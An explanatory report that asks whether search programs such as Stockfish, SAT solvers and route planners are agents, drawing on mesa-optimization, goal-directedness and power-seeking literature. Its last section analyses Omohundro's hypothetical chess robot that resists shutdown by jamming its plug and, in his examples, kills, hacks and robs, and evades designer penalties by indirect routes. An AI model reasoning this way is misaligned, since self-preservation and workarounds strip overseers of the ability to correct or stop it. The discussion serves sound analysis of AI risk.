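# Chess engines, SAT solvers and route planners: is a program that searches an agent or a tool?

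## What is the search criterion, and why test it on everyday search programs?

A search program solves a problem by generating many candidate answers and keeping the ones that score best or that meet a set of constraints. A chess engine generates sequences of moves, and a route planner generates paths through a road network. A SAT solver, which engineers use to check circuit designs and software, generates assignments of true and false to the variables of a logical formula. Programmers have been writing all three for decades, and people treat them as ordinary tools. Almost nobody is alarmed that the chess app on a phone may examine millions of positions before it moves.

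Some arguments about AI risk rest on the proposal that a system counts as an agent, or as dangerous, when it searches internally over plans. This report calls that proposal the search criterion. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. A tool computes an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. Taken literally, the criterion classifies a phone's chess app and a car's navigation system as agents, so either the criterion or the ordinary view that these programs are tools needs correcting.

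The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI. Yet they also give a chess program that uses minimax, a search that assumes each side always picks its best move, as an example of software that may fall outside the legal definition of AI. The Commission's reason is that such a program applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. The guidelines are not binding, but in this case the Commission gave learning much more weight than search.

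### A route problem searched by hand

Suppose a driver wants to get from junction A to junction D on a map with two other junctions, B and C. The roads, with driving times in minutes, are A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 3, B–D 3 and C–D 8. If no route may visit a junction twice, there are four candidate routes.

| Route | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A–B–D | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A–C–B–D | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| A–C–D | 2 + 8 = 10 |
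| A–B–C–D | 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 |

These four routes make up the search space, the set of candidates that a program can represent and consider. The evaluation function gives each candidate a score, here its total time, where lower is better. The transition model determines which state follows from a state and an action. For example, taking the A–C road from A puts the driver at C. In chess, the rules of the game are the transition model.

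The search returns A–B–D. A driver who always took the shortest next road would have gone A–C–B–D and taken a minute longer. The program therefore has to compare whole routes, though it does not have to finish all of them. Once it has found a route of 7 minutes, it can drop A–B–C–D on reaching C, because that route has already taken 7 minutes and has another road to go. Real planners and chess engines get much of their speed from rejecting options early in this way.

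If a route planner displays the route A, B, D and a person decides whether to follow it, the program is a tool. Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build advanced AI as "tool AI" rests on that arrangement. If the planner sends the same route to a steering system instead, the two together become an agent, at least loosely, although the search has not changed.

### The definition of an optimizer

The best-known form of the criterion comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The objective function is roughly what a game programmer would call the evaluation function.

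This definition classifies a system by its internal algorithm, whatever its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained this choice with a maze example. If a program is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit, you cannot tell from its good performance whether it has learned to reach the exit or the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the two kinds of program go to different places. Hubinger also argued that once a system searches a large space and selects by some criterion, that criterion has become "an objective of sorts", because so much selection has gone into the output.

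The worry in the 2019 paper was about neural networks that develop a search of their own during training, with an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model of when this would pay:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Here *P* is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. *N* is the number of situations that each need a different policy, *x* is the amount of search the trained system does in each situation, and *f(x)* is the optimization training must use to produce a system capable of that much search. The optimization left over is divided among all *N* situations, while the system's own search applies in full to each one. Adding one more bit of search therefore helps whenever it takes fewer than *N* bits of optimization from training. The model is crude, as its inventors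 admit, but it explains why they expected search to arise in varied environments. Their leading examples are chess, Go and shogi, and they describe the tree search that programmers wrote into the best programs for those games as "explicitly making an optimizer".

So a chess engine meets the definition, according to those who proposed it, and so does a route planner. Hubinger and colleagues state that planning algorithms are optimizers, and one of their examples, a general procedure for finding a path through any maze, is more or less a route planner.

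The SAT solver is an awkward case because its search has a pass/fail test but hardly an objective. Given a logical formula, a SAT (satisfiability) solver looks for an assignment that makes the whole formula true, or reports that none exists. For example, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) is true exactly when y and z are both true, whatever x is. Two of the eight possible assignments therefore pass, and nothing ranks one above the other. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) uses the SAT solver as a standard example of an optimizer. A reader objected that gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, at least reduces a loss, whereas a solver has no implied goal.

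The objection is fair, but it matters less than it might seem to. Some solvers do keep a score, counting the clauses that an assignment satisfies and searching for assignments that raise the count. Repeated yes-or-no questions can also replace a score. To find the fastest route from A to D, one can ask whether there is a route of 8 minutes or less, then 7, then 6. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the best route takes 7 minutes. The difference between a constraint and an objective is then largely a matter of who or what lowers the threshold, so it seems reasonable to say that the solver very nearly meets the definition.

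Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world", and never called any of these programs dangerous. They also concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The search criterion alone omits both qualifications. The guided missile, an example from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), gives reason to doubt that search is necessary. It tracks its target with a simple model of the world but probably steers by explicit formulae, without search. It would then have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, while a chess program would have one.

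The remaining question is whether the criterion is sufficient, and everyday search programs are a good place to test it because people can read their code. When Hubinger was asked on AXRP how often trained neural networks are optimizers in this sense, he answered "I have no idea", since nobody could look inside them well enough to tell. Matters have improved since, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still reports no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems. By contrast, a conventional chess engine has its search and evaluation function in its source code, and it has a long record of use.

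### Solving a problem and steering the world

Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguishes two senses of "optimizer" in a post. An optimizer_1 solves a stated computational problem. Examples are SAT solvers and linear program solvers, which maximise a weighted sum within linear limits. An optimizer_2 steers its environment towards some state, as people do.

A program can run an optimization algorithm without pushing its environment in a consistent direction, and the reverse is also possible. If a linear program solver is connected to an environment, there is no reason to expect its output to push that environment in any direction, unless someone makes the connection in an unusually inventive way. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error and stores the results in a lookup table, does come to push its environment in a consistent direction, but it runs no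 optimization algorithm internally.

Skalse was criticizing a passage in *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines software that manages its own search so cleverly that it finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing "potential interrupters (such as human beings)". Steve Omohundro had made a similar prediction about a chess-playing robot. In Skalse's view, Bostrom starts with a strong optimizer_1 and ends with an optimizer_2 without explaining the change.

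One reader replied that the distinction exists only in theory, because any running program is a physical machine, so every optimizer_1 is already an optimizer_2 behind guardrails, and guardrails fail. Skalse had anticipated a similar objection by comparing two computers, one that solves very large linear programs very quickly and another that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. These are plainly different machines, and the first, which is harmless, may well be the better solver.

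The pair does show that the concepts differ, but not whether a given optimizer_1 could turn into an optimizer_2. Skalse agreed that people should examine that question case by case. Another commenter suggested that an optimizer_1 will not generally rewrite itself, but a training process can rewrite it from outside. That does not apply to a conventional SAT solver, since nobody trains its code by gradient descent. A third suggestion was that the difference lies in knowledge. If someone encodes the dynamics of the world as a SAT formula and asks an extremely powerful solver for actions that achieve some goal, the solver starts to look like an optimizer_2.

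### Planning as one trait among several

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, found the 2019 definition promising but flawed. It is hard to say what a human brain represents "explicitly", if anything. The definition also doesn't distinguish gradient descent, which improves a solution by small local steps, from a planner such as a person. Ngo instead proposed six traits of goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Ngo did not rate chess engines, but the traits are easy enough to apply to a conventional one.

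| Trait | Meaning | Conventional chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | None |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | Very high, within the legal moves |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | High, with positions as the outcomes |
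| Scale | Its choices respond to effects over large distances and long times | Stops at the end of the game |
| Coherence | Is internally unified behind the plan it judges best | High |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | High, since it searches again after each reply |

An engine can therefore do very well on four of the six traits and still seem harmless to nearly everyone, perhaps because it falls short on the other two, self-awareness and scale. Ngo rates simpler devices, judging that a calculator probably has none of the traits, and that a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes people around congestion, and may have traces of the others.

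In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks which systems would have reason to seek power, a slightly different question. Besides advanced capabilities, he requires agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. A strategically aware planner could predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use the same model to choose its plans.

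Carlsmith counts DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, and excludes thermostats and bottle caps. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. Route planners are harder to place. They choose a route to do well on an objective, but they do not execute it. Carlsmith, who admits he has not investigated the matter, also describes Google-Maps-like planning as relying on a "fairly impoverished" model of the world.

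Not everyone thinks the missing ingredients matter. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. Bensinger thinks it lies in the plans themselves, meaning any sequence of actions that can push the world into a state that is sufficiently hard to reach. On this view, a chess engine would be safe because its plans are only about chess, and a program that searched over plans for the world would be dangerous even with little or no self-awareness.

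### What might be keeping these programs harmless

The trouble with using chess engines as evidence is that they lack several suspicious features at once, so their good record cannot show which absence matters. SAT solvers and route planners help because they lack different ones. There are five explanations worth testing:

- The program may work in a closed formal domain, where written rules completely fix the states, actions and outcomes. No legal chess move reaches outside the board, so no plan made of legal moves does either. Route planners strain this explanation, since roads close and traffic changes.
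- Its evaluation function may be fixed before the search starts, so that nothing the search turns up can alter what counts as a good result. A fixed function can still be a bad one, and a stronger search is then better at finding its mistakes.
- It may have no world model, meaning no representation of the world outside the formal problem that it could use to predict what happens there. A page on agent foundations, *Agents are dangerous*, ties the danger of general-purpose search to this: only the system's world model limits what it can optimize. A road map is a world model of a very thin kind, so the question becomes how thick one has to be.
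- It may have no model of itself. The searcher, meaning the running program and its hardware, is absent from the candidates it considers, and nothing in a tree of chess moves corresponds to the power switch.
- Its output may be small and readable, with a person standing between the answer and the world. A driver can ignore a bad turn. This one cannot be the whole story for chess, because engines also play on internet servers, where they send their own moves and no person approves them.

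## How does a chess engine choose its moves?

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers write and test in public, and it regularly wins championships between engines. Given a position, it generates the legal moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions where these lines of play stop, and returns the first move of the line that scores best when both sides play well. This is search as the search criterion defines it. Most of the engineering goes into skipping lines, because the full tree of moves is far too big for any computer to search.

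### What a position contains

Every node of the tree is a chess position, which the program stores as a small block of data. In Stockfish's 2025 source code, these fields describe the state of the game:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Pieces | Which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares |
| Side to move | White or Black |
| Castling rights | Which castling moves (king and rook together) each side still has |
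| En passant square | Where a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares |
| Fifty-move counter | Moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move; after fifty by each side, a player can claim a draw |
| Repetition | Whether the same position has occurred before, since a third occurrence allows a draw |
| Game ply | Moves by either side since the game began |
| Variant | Standard chess, or Chess960, which shuffles the back row |

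The rest is bookkeeping that speeds up the search or lets the program take a move back. It includes the piece last captured, running counts of material, the pieces that give check, and hash keys, numbers that identify a position. Each state also links to the one before it so the program can detect repeated positions.

One function plays a move and updates the position, and another undoes the move. Together they are the engine's transition model, and its predictions are exact. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess Position* gives 218 as the largest number of legal moves in any position and 10^46 as an upper bound on the number of reachable positions. The search space is enormous, but each position in it is only an arrangement of pieces and a few counters.

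### A small tree with a cut-off

Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a program using minimax explores White's moves and Black's replies, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leaves White best off after Black's best reply.

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The scores are in pawns, and a positive score favours White.

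| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| C | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

White should play C. Move B leads to the most attractive position in the table, at +1.1, but Black would not allow it.

Plain minimax scores all nine positions, but alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer after scoring seven. It first scores the three replies to A and finds that White can get at least +0.2. The first reply to B then gives −0.3. Black's other replies could only lower the value of B, which is already worse than A, so the program skips them. This is called a cut-off. The program has to score all three replies to C, which turns out to be the best move. The method is named after two bounds that it updates as it searches. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already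 be sure of, and beta is the most that the opponent has to allow. When alpha reaches beta, the program stops searching that position.

The saving depends on the order. If the program examines C first, and the strongest reply first in every row, it scores only five positions. If it takes the moves in the order B, A, C, it scores all nine. In general, with *b* moves per position and a depth of *d* plies, minimax scores $b^d$ positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores

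$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

which grows roughly as $b^{d/2}$. For 30 moves and 8 plies, that means 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. Stockfish's developers recorded a speed of about 13.6 million positions per second on 16 processor threads. At that speed the larger job would take over thirteen hours and the smaller one about a tenth of a second. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so real programs land somewhere in between.

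### Deepening one ply at a time

Stockfish gets a good move ordering by searching the same position to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and so on, a procedure called iterative deepening. The repetition adds little time because each round is much shorter than the next, and the results of each round show which moves to try first in the next one. Iterative deepening also gives the program a move to play whenever someone stops the search.

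*UCI & Commands*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, shows a sample run from the opening position. After searching 20 positions, the engine's best move is the king's pawn to e4. The top choice then changes seven times, between e4, d4 and a knight move, before settling on e4 from depth 10 onwards. The user stopped the run at depth 13, after 184 milliseconds and 45,531 positions.

Searching deeper improves a chess engine's play by less and less. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports matches that the developers played between copies of the engine searching to different depths. The copy searching to depth 8 scored 75 per cent against the copy searching to depth 7, a gap of about 191 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. At depth 18 against depth 17, the deeper copy scored 57 per cent, a gap of about 52 points.

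Different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, if Black answers White's first move with a pawn to e6, White can play pawns to e4 and d4 in either order and reach the same board. Stockfish therefore stores the results of earlier searches in a transposition table, a large block of memory indexed by each position's hash key. If the stored search was deep enough, the engine can use its result instead of searching again. When the developers cut this table from 64 megabytes to 1 megabyte in games of about a minute per side, Stockfish lost roughly 48 Elo points.

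A winning position is worth much less when the fifty-move counter has nearly run out, so once that counter reaches 14, the program mixes it into the table's key. The same arrangement of pieces can then have several entries.

### Discarding most of the moves

Alpha-beta loses nothing, because the final score is the one that minimax would have produced. But even with good ordering it would not take the engine anywhere near the depths it reaches, so Stockfish also uses shortcuts that can be wrong. Stockfish's *General terms*, the project's glossary, describes the main ones:

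- Late move reductions: the engine searches moves that come late in the ordering to a shallower depth, and it looks again if one of them turns out better than expected.
- Late move pruning: after the first few moves, it skips the remaining quiet moves altogether. A quiet move is, roughly, one that captures nothing.
- Futility pruning: it skips quiet moves in a position that already scores far below alpha, since a quiet move seldom improves a position by much.
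- Null-move pruning: it lets one side pass, and if that side still does well enough, it abandons the branch.
- Extensions: it searches forcing moves such as checks deeper than the rest.

In Stockfish's output, "depth 20" means that the engine is on round 20 of its search, not that it has examined every line to 20 plies. Most lines stop much earlier and some run deeper.

From the opening position there are 4,865,609 legal sequences of five plies, but Stockfish 18 finished its depth-5 round after searching 541 positions. It searched 782,174 positions to reach depth 20 and about 495 million to reach depth 50. The depth-50 figure works out at about 1.5 moves per ply, while a typical position offers 20 to 40.

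The developers admit that Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth, because it has discarded the branch that contains it. Later rounds usually bring the branch back. Discarding branches has clearly been worthwhile, since version 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 49, and version 17 is much stronger. Depth does not mean quite the same thing in both versions, but the comparison is still evidence against judging a searcher by how many candidates it generates, since much of Stockfish's progress has come from generating fewer.

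### Looking past the horizon

Wherever the search stops, it may miss something important on the next move. *The horizon problem*, a page of University of Vermont course notes, explains that this could be a very good move for either the player or the opponent.

Suppose the last ply of a line is White's queen taking a pawn that another pawn defends. A program that counts material there scores White as a pawn ahead. On the next ply Black recaptures, and because a queen is worth nine pawns, White is eight pawns behind. A program that always stopped at a fixed depth would give up its queen in this way.

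The remedy is to score only quiet positions. When the main search runs out of depth, Stockfish starts a second search, the quiescence search, which looks mainly at captures. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a walk-through of the code, traces how the routine calls itself after each capture until none is left and only then scores the position. Neither side has to capture, so a player who would be worse off after taking a piece can decline and keep the current score. The routine also checks for draws and looks in the transposition table.

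A small neural network, which the engine's developers train beforehand, scores the positions. A second search limits the horizon effect but cannot eliminate it, so the engine can still miss a slow plan that needs ten quiet moves.

### What the engine returns, and when

Stockfish has no board and no graphics. It exchanges lines of text with another program, usually a chess interface, by a standard called UCI, the Universal Chess Interface. The interface first sends a position, either as a list of moves or in FEN, a one-line notation for the board, and then the command "go". In the sample run from the opening position, the last full report before the end contained:

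- a depth of 13, with the longest line reaching 14 plies
- a score of 38 centipawns, or 0.38 of a pawn
- a line of play, beginning with pawns to e4 and e6, then pawns to d4 and d5

The engine then printed its final answer, "bestmove e2e4 ponder e7e6", which gives its move and the reply its search found to be best for the opponent. Stockfish's developers have scaled the score so that 1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.00 means an almost certain draw, which makes it more an estimate of the result than a count of pawns. Labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" come from the websites that display the output. The standard has no message for an engine to resign or offer a draw, so the interface or its user handles both.

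Under the *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), an engine starts up and waits for input, calculates when it receives a "go" command, prints its move and goes back to waiting. The interface can limit the time, the depth or the number of positions searched. It can also send "go infinite", which makes Stockfish search until it receives a "stop" command, even if its answer has already settled. Engines can search during the opponent's thinking time too, which players call pondering, but only if the interface tells them to. When an engine plays on an internet server, a small connecting program sends it the position, waits for the move and posts it, and the engine works the same way as it does for a person.

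Before version 19, an impossible position could crash the program. The developers had assumed that interfaces would send valid positions, because full checking is complicated and the standard had no established way to report such an error. Version 19 checks more strictly. If it cannot accept a position or command, it prints "CRITICAL ERROR" with the command and the reason, then shuts down. In a note on an earlier version of the change, logged in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026), a developer explains that the engine rejects only positions it may not handle correctly. An illegal position that causes no trouble can still get a search and a best move.

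### How strong it is

Stockfish 19 is the current version as of early December 2026. Its release commit, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), dates from 5 September. In Stockfish's own tests it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, enough to score about 56 per cent in a match against it. It also won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, a pair being two games from the same opening with colours swapped. Version 18 came out on 31 January and was up to 46 points stronger than version 17.

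The top engines draw nearly every game from a balanced start, so testers choose openings that already favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, and testers compare their results over both games. Even a result that looks lopsided, such as 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, is a difference of only about 60 Elo points.

Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest machines, according to its developers, who also describe it as stronger than any human even when it runs on old or cheap hardware. How much stronger is hard to say. Neowin's *Stockfish can crush you at chess even more efficiently*, a 2021 news report, put version 14.1 ahead of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, by 684 rating points. If that gap is accurate, Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against it, the equivalent of four draws.

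Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's isn't sound, because Carlsen's comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against engines, and a rating means something only relative to the players in the same pool. To put Stockfish on the human scale, people would have to play it until they had at least a few draws and wins, which its developers consider almost impossible.

Time handicaps give another rough measure. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. The engine has since improved, and version 18 is rated 244 points above version 11 on the Computer Chess Index list (2026) for games of about a minute per side.

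### What no variable in the search stands for

Stockfish's search hardly models the opponent as a person. It scores each position from the point of view of the side to move, and to examine a reply it calls the same search function again and reverses the sign of the result. The search picks the opponent's moves using Stockfish's own evaluation function, so it doesn't set traps that would work only on a nervous or careless player. The closest the project came to modelling a particular opponent was "contempt", a setting in versions around 10 that made the engine avoid draws, which is useful against weaker players. It was a single number, and the developers later removed it.

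The computer is also missing from the search tree. Stockfish has settings for the number of threads, the size of its hash table and the delay to allow for a slow network, and it reads the clock to decide how long to search. But these numbers belong to the program that runs the search. No position contains them and no move in the tree can change them, so the engine can't consider a line in which it ends up with more memory.

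The search tree also leaves out the power supply and anything else that could stop the engine from outside the game. A user can close the program during a search, and some interfaces will kill an engine that takes too long to answer their first command, but every branch of the tree ends in checkmate, a draw or a position that the engine scores without searching further.

The search also puts no value on the next game. It scores a win the same whether the user then plays again or deletes the program. When a new game begins, the interface normally sends a command that clears the transposition table. If it doesn't, old results stay in memory, but they are only scores of chess positions.

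## Would a chess-playing robot resist being switched off?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that, unlike Stockfish, values the next game, and predicted that it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. People often cite the example to show that a harmless goal can make a machine dangerous. It seems to conflict with the fact that chess engines have become far stronger than any human player without resisting being switched off.

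In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, where Omohundro spoke about it in March. Another speaker had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by guessing that some listeners would rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could be harmful too, and that a carelessly designed one would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk* transcript).

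### From winning games to robbing banks

Omohundro's chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) starts with a robot whose only goal is to win lots of games against good opponents. It always takes the action most likely to further that goal. Without power it would win no more games, so it develops the subgoal of staying plugged in. If someone keeps trying to unplug it, it eventually develops the subgoal of stopping that person permanently. Omohundro adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that nothing in the robot's simple goal rules out murder.

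The other drives follow similarly. The robot resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would help its play, so it breaks into other people's computers. Money buys chess books and tutors, so it robs people at cash machines. Copies of the robot could play more games and would protect it against the loss of any one machine. Omohundro thinks that almost any simple goal would lead to the same instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many different final goals. He allows for "perverse" exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

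Philosophers still dispute the general thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but concludes that it may have little predictive use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support fears that AI will disempower humanity.

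*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional. The conditional about being switched off has two conditions: the machine's goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess. Any chess computer on a desk satisfies the second condition, but this affects its behavior only if the machine represents the fact and uses it to choose what to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), who model the drives mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state this requirement when they discuss a machine that makes paperclips. They write that it has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips if it were gone.

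### The formula for a rational agent

The 2012 chapter gives the rule that a fully rational agent follows. Slightly simplified, it is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\; P(h \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,a,\,a_{t+1},\ldots,a_N)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent senses, up to a final time step *N*, and the sum covers every history that fits what it has sensed so far. Each numbered *a* is the action at that step. The utility function *U* gives a number to each history, and *P*, the agent's prior, gives the probability of each history given a series of actions. For each available action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible history by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, assuming it will keep choosing this way.

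For this rule to make a robot guard its plug, the robot needs three things:

- a prior that covers events in the room, such as a person reaching for the socket
- actions that change how likely those events are
- a utility function that counts games after the current one

Stockfish has a counterpart to each of these, but only within a single game of chess.

No real machine could follow the rule exactly. Omohundro calculates that the work grows in proportion to $N S^N A^N$, where *N* is the number of time steps and *S* and *A* are the numbers of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and only ten time steps, the calculation needs 10<sup>21</sup> steps. It would take about 63,000 years at 500 million steps per second, which is as many steps as Stockfish searches positions at its fastest. Omohundro therefore expects real systems to approximate the rule, and argues that the drives apply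 to them almost as strongly.

The utility function in the formula scores sensations, so a robot could do well by deceiving itself. In his talk, Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot will have some internal register of how many games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it does not need to play chess, because a small subprogram can increase the number. He compared this to a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own pleasure centres. His remedy was to define utility by what people want to happen in the world. A robot that cheated in this way might still resist being switched off if cutting the power would wipe the register.

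### An off-switch calculation

Suppose a robot wins 15 of the 20 games it plays each day, and its owner will scrap it after 100 days whatever happens. There is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will unplug it for good this morning. The robot can jam the plug into the socket before the owner arrives. This is certain to prevent the unplugging, but it strains the robot's arm and makes it miss a day's play.

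The robot's expected number of wins is 0.9 × 100 × 15 = 1,350 if it leaves the plug alone and 99 × 15 = 1,485 if it jams the plug. A robot that follows the formula and counts only its own wins will therefore jam the plug. It would do so even if jamming worked only half the time, since its expected number of wins would still be about 1,411.

More generally, with *T* days left, a chance *p* of losing them all and a cost of *c* days for certain protection, resisting pays when

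$$pT > c$$

The number of wins per day cancels out of this calculation, so a robot that plays chess well has no more reason to resist than one that plays badly. But the number of days it has left matters a great deal. With 5 days left instead of 100, the robot expects 67.5 wins if it does nothing and 60 if it jams the plug, so it does nothing.

The result also depends on whose wins count. Omohundro notes in the chapter that a chess robot might value only games played by the original program on its original hardware, or games played by its copies, or good chess by any system. If the owner would unplug the robot only to install a newer one that wins 18 games a day, a robot that counts every machine's wins equally expects 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 1,530 wins from leaving the plug alone, which is more than 1,485. Omohundro agrees that such a robot would sacrifice itself for a better player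 that was equally dedicated. He expects it to protect itself in most other cases, because it can be surer of its own commitment than of another machine's.

A designer could also subtract 500 points for jamming the plug, lowering that option's score to 985. Omohundro doubts that such fixes work. If the robot loses utility whenever it comes within ten feet of a cash machine, he says, it can stand ten feet away and rob people there. If the designer penalizes stealing by force, the robot might hire somebody else to do it. Similarly, a penalty for jamming the plug would not apply to hiding the owner's keys.

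Some researchers want to change the preference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that have no preference between any two sequences of events in which they are shut down at different times. The calculation above assumes that the robot prefers 100 days of chess to 5, but a robot built this way would not.

### The same facts, given to an engine

Suppose Stockfish's kind of search runs in the same room, where it could also be unplugged. In the small tree from the account of alpha-beta pruning, White's moves A, B and C scored +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4 after Black's best reply, so the engine plays C. Here is what happens to the robot and the engine as the chance of unplugging rises.

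| Chance that the owner pulls the plug | Robot's expected wins, plug left alone | Robot's expected wins, plug jammed | Robot's choice | Engine's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 1,485 | Leave it | C |
| 1% | 1,485 | 1,485 | Either | C |
| 10% | 1,350 | 1,485 | Jam it | C |
| 50% | 750 | 1,485 | Jam it | C |

The owner's plan to switch off the engine cannot affect which move it picks, because nothing in the chess position or the engine's settings records that plan. Switching it off during the search would only stop it from returning a move.

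Telling a chess engine the chance *p* that it will lose power before the game ends would not make much difference to its play. If that chance is the same whichever move it makes, a move worth *v* becomes worth (1 − *p*)*v* + *pu*, where *u* is the value of an unfinished game. Every move's value is scaled by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so the best move stays the best unless the power is certain to fail.

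The ranking could change if the risk grew with the length of the game. Suppose there is a 1 per cent risk of losing power on each move, and an unfinished game is worth nothing. A line that wins 80 per cent of the time in 10 moves is then worth 0.99<sup>10</sup> × 0.80, or about 0.72. A line that wins 95 per cent of the time in 40 moves is worth only about 0.64, so the engine would choose the shorter line. This response to the threat of unplugging is perhaps a very faint version of what Omohundro had in mind, but the engine can only try to finish the game in fewer moves, because none of its moves can affect the plug.

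### Broersen's objection

In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 blog post for the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, Jan Broersen of Utrecht University argues that people define both the search algorithm and the search space, so the goals belong to those people. He is willing to set that point aside, since talk of a program's goals may be useful to designers. His main objection is that a search program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. He says it is impossible by definition for more computing power to lead a chess program to pursue its goal outside that space, because the goal does not apply there.

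Broersen then considers a chess program whose search space does include actions beyond the game. He concedes that such a program can be expected to find the strategies Omohundro describes. For example, people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. But he thinks this case begs the question, because the designers themselves put in the dangerous actions.

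Broersen is right about Stockfish, which would use more computing power only to search further into the same tree. The objection also counts against some of what Omohundro said in the talk, where he applied his claim to almost every "sufficiently powerful" AI system, including all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference. If "powerful" means very good at a task, chess engines are a counterexample, since they have been better than any human for years and have developed none of the drives.

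But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions *in the world* most likely to achieve its goal, and he assumed that it has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. On that reading, a system's power is how much of the world it can model and affect, and Stockfish has almost none. The argument still holds, but for fewer systems than "any design" suggests.

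Omohundro need not accept that the extended case merely assumes its conclusion. The drone's designers gave it the ability to kill, but nobody programmed it with the information that killing would help at chess. Omohundro claims that a search over a wide enough set of actions will find that connection unaided, and anyone who is unsurprised by the drone has already accepted this claim.

Omohundro argues that a narrow system could become a wider one by improving itself. He expects almost any system to benefit from better algorithms and to treat barriers as problems to solve. If an operating system keeps a program away from its own machine code, the program might build other agents to do the forbidden computation. The 2012 chapter makes these steps conditional on the robot having access to its source code or learning about the internet. A chess engine's search considers only legal chess moves,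 so it cannot propose rewriting the engine's code. Volunteers make those improvements instead.

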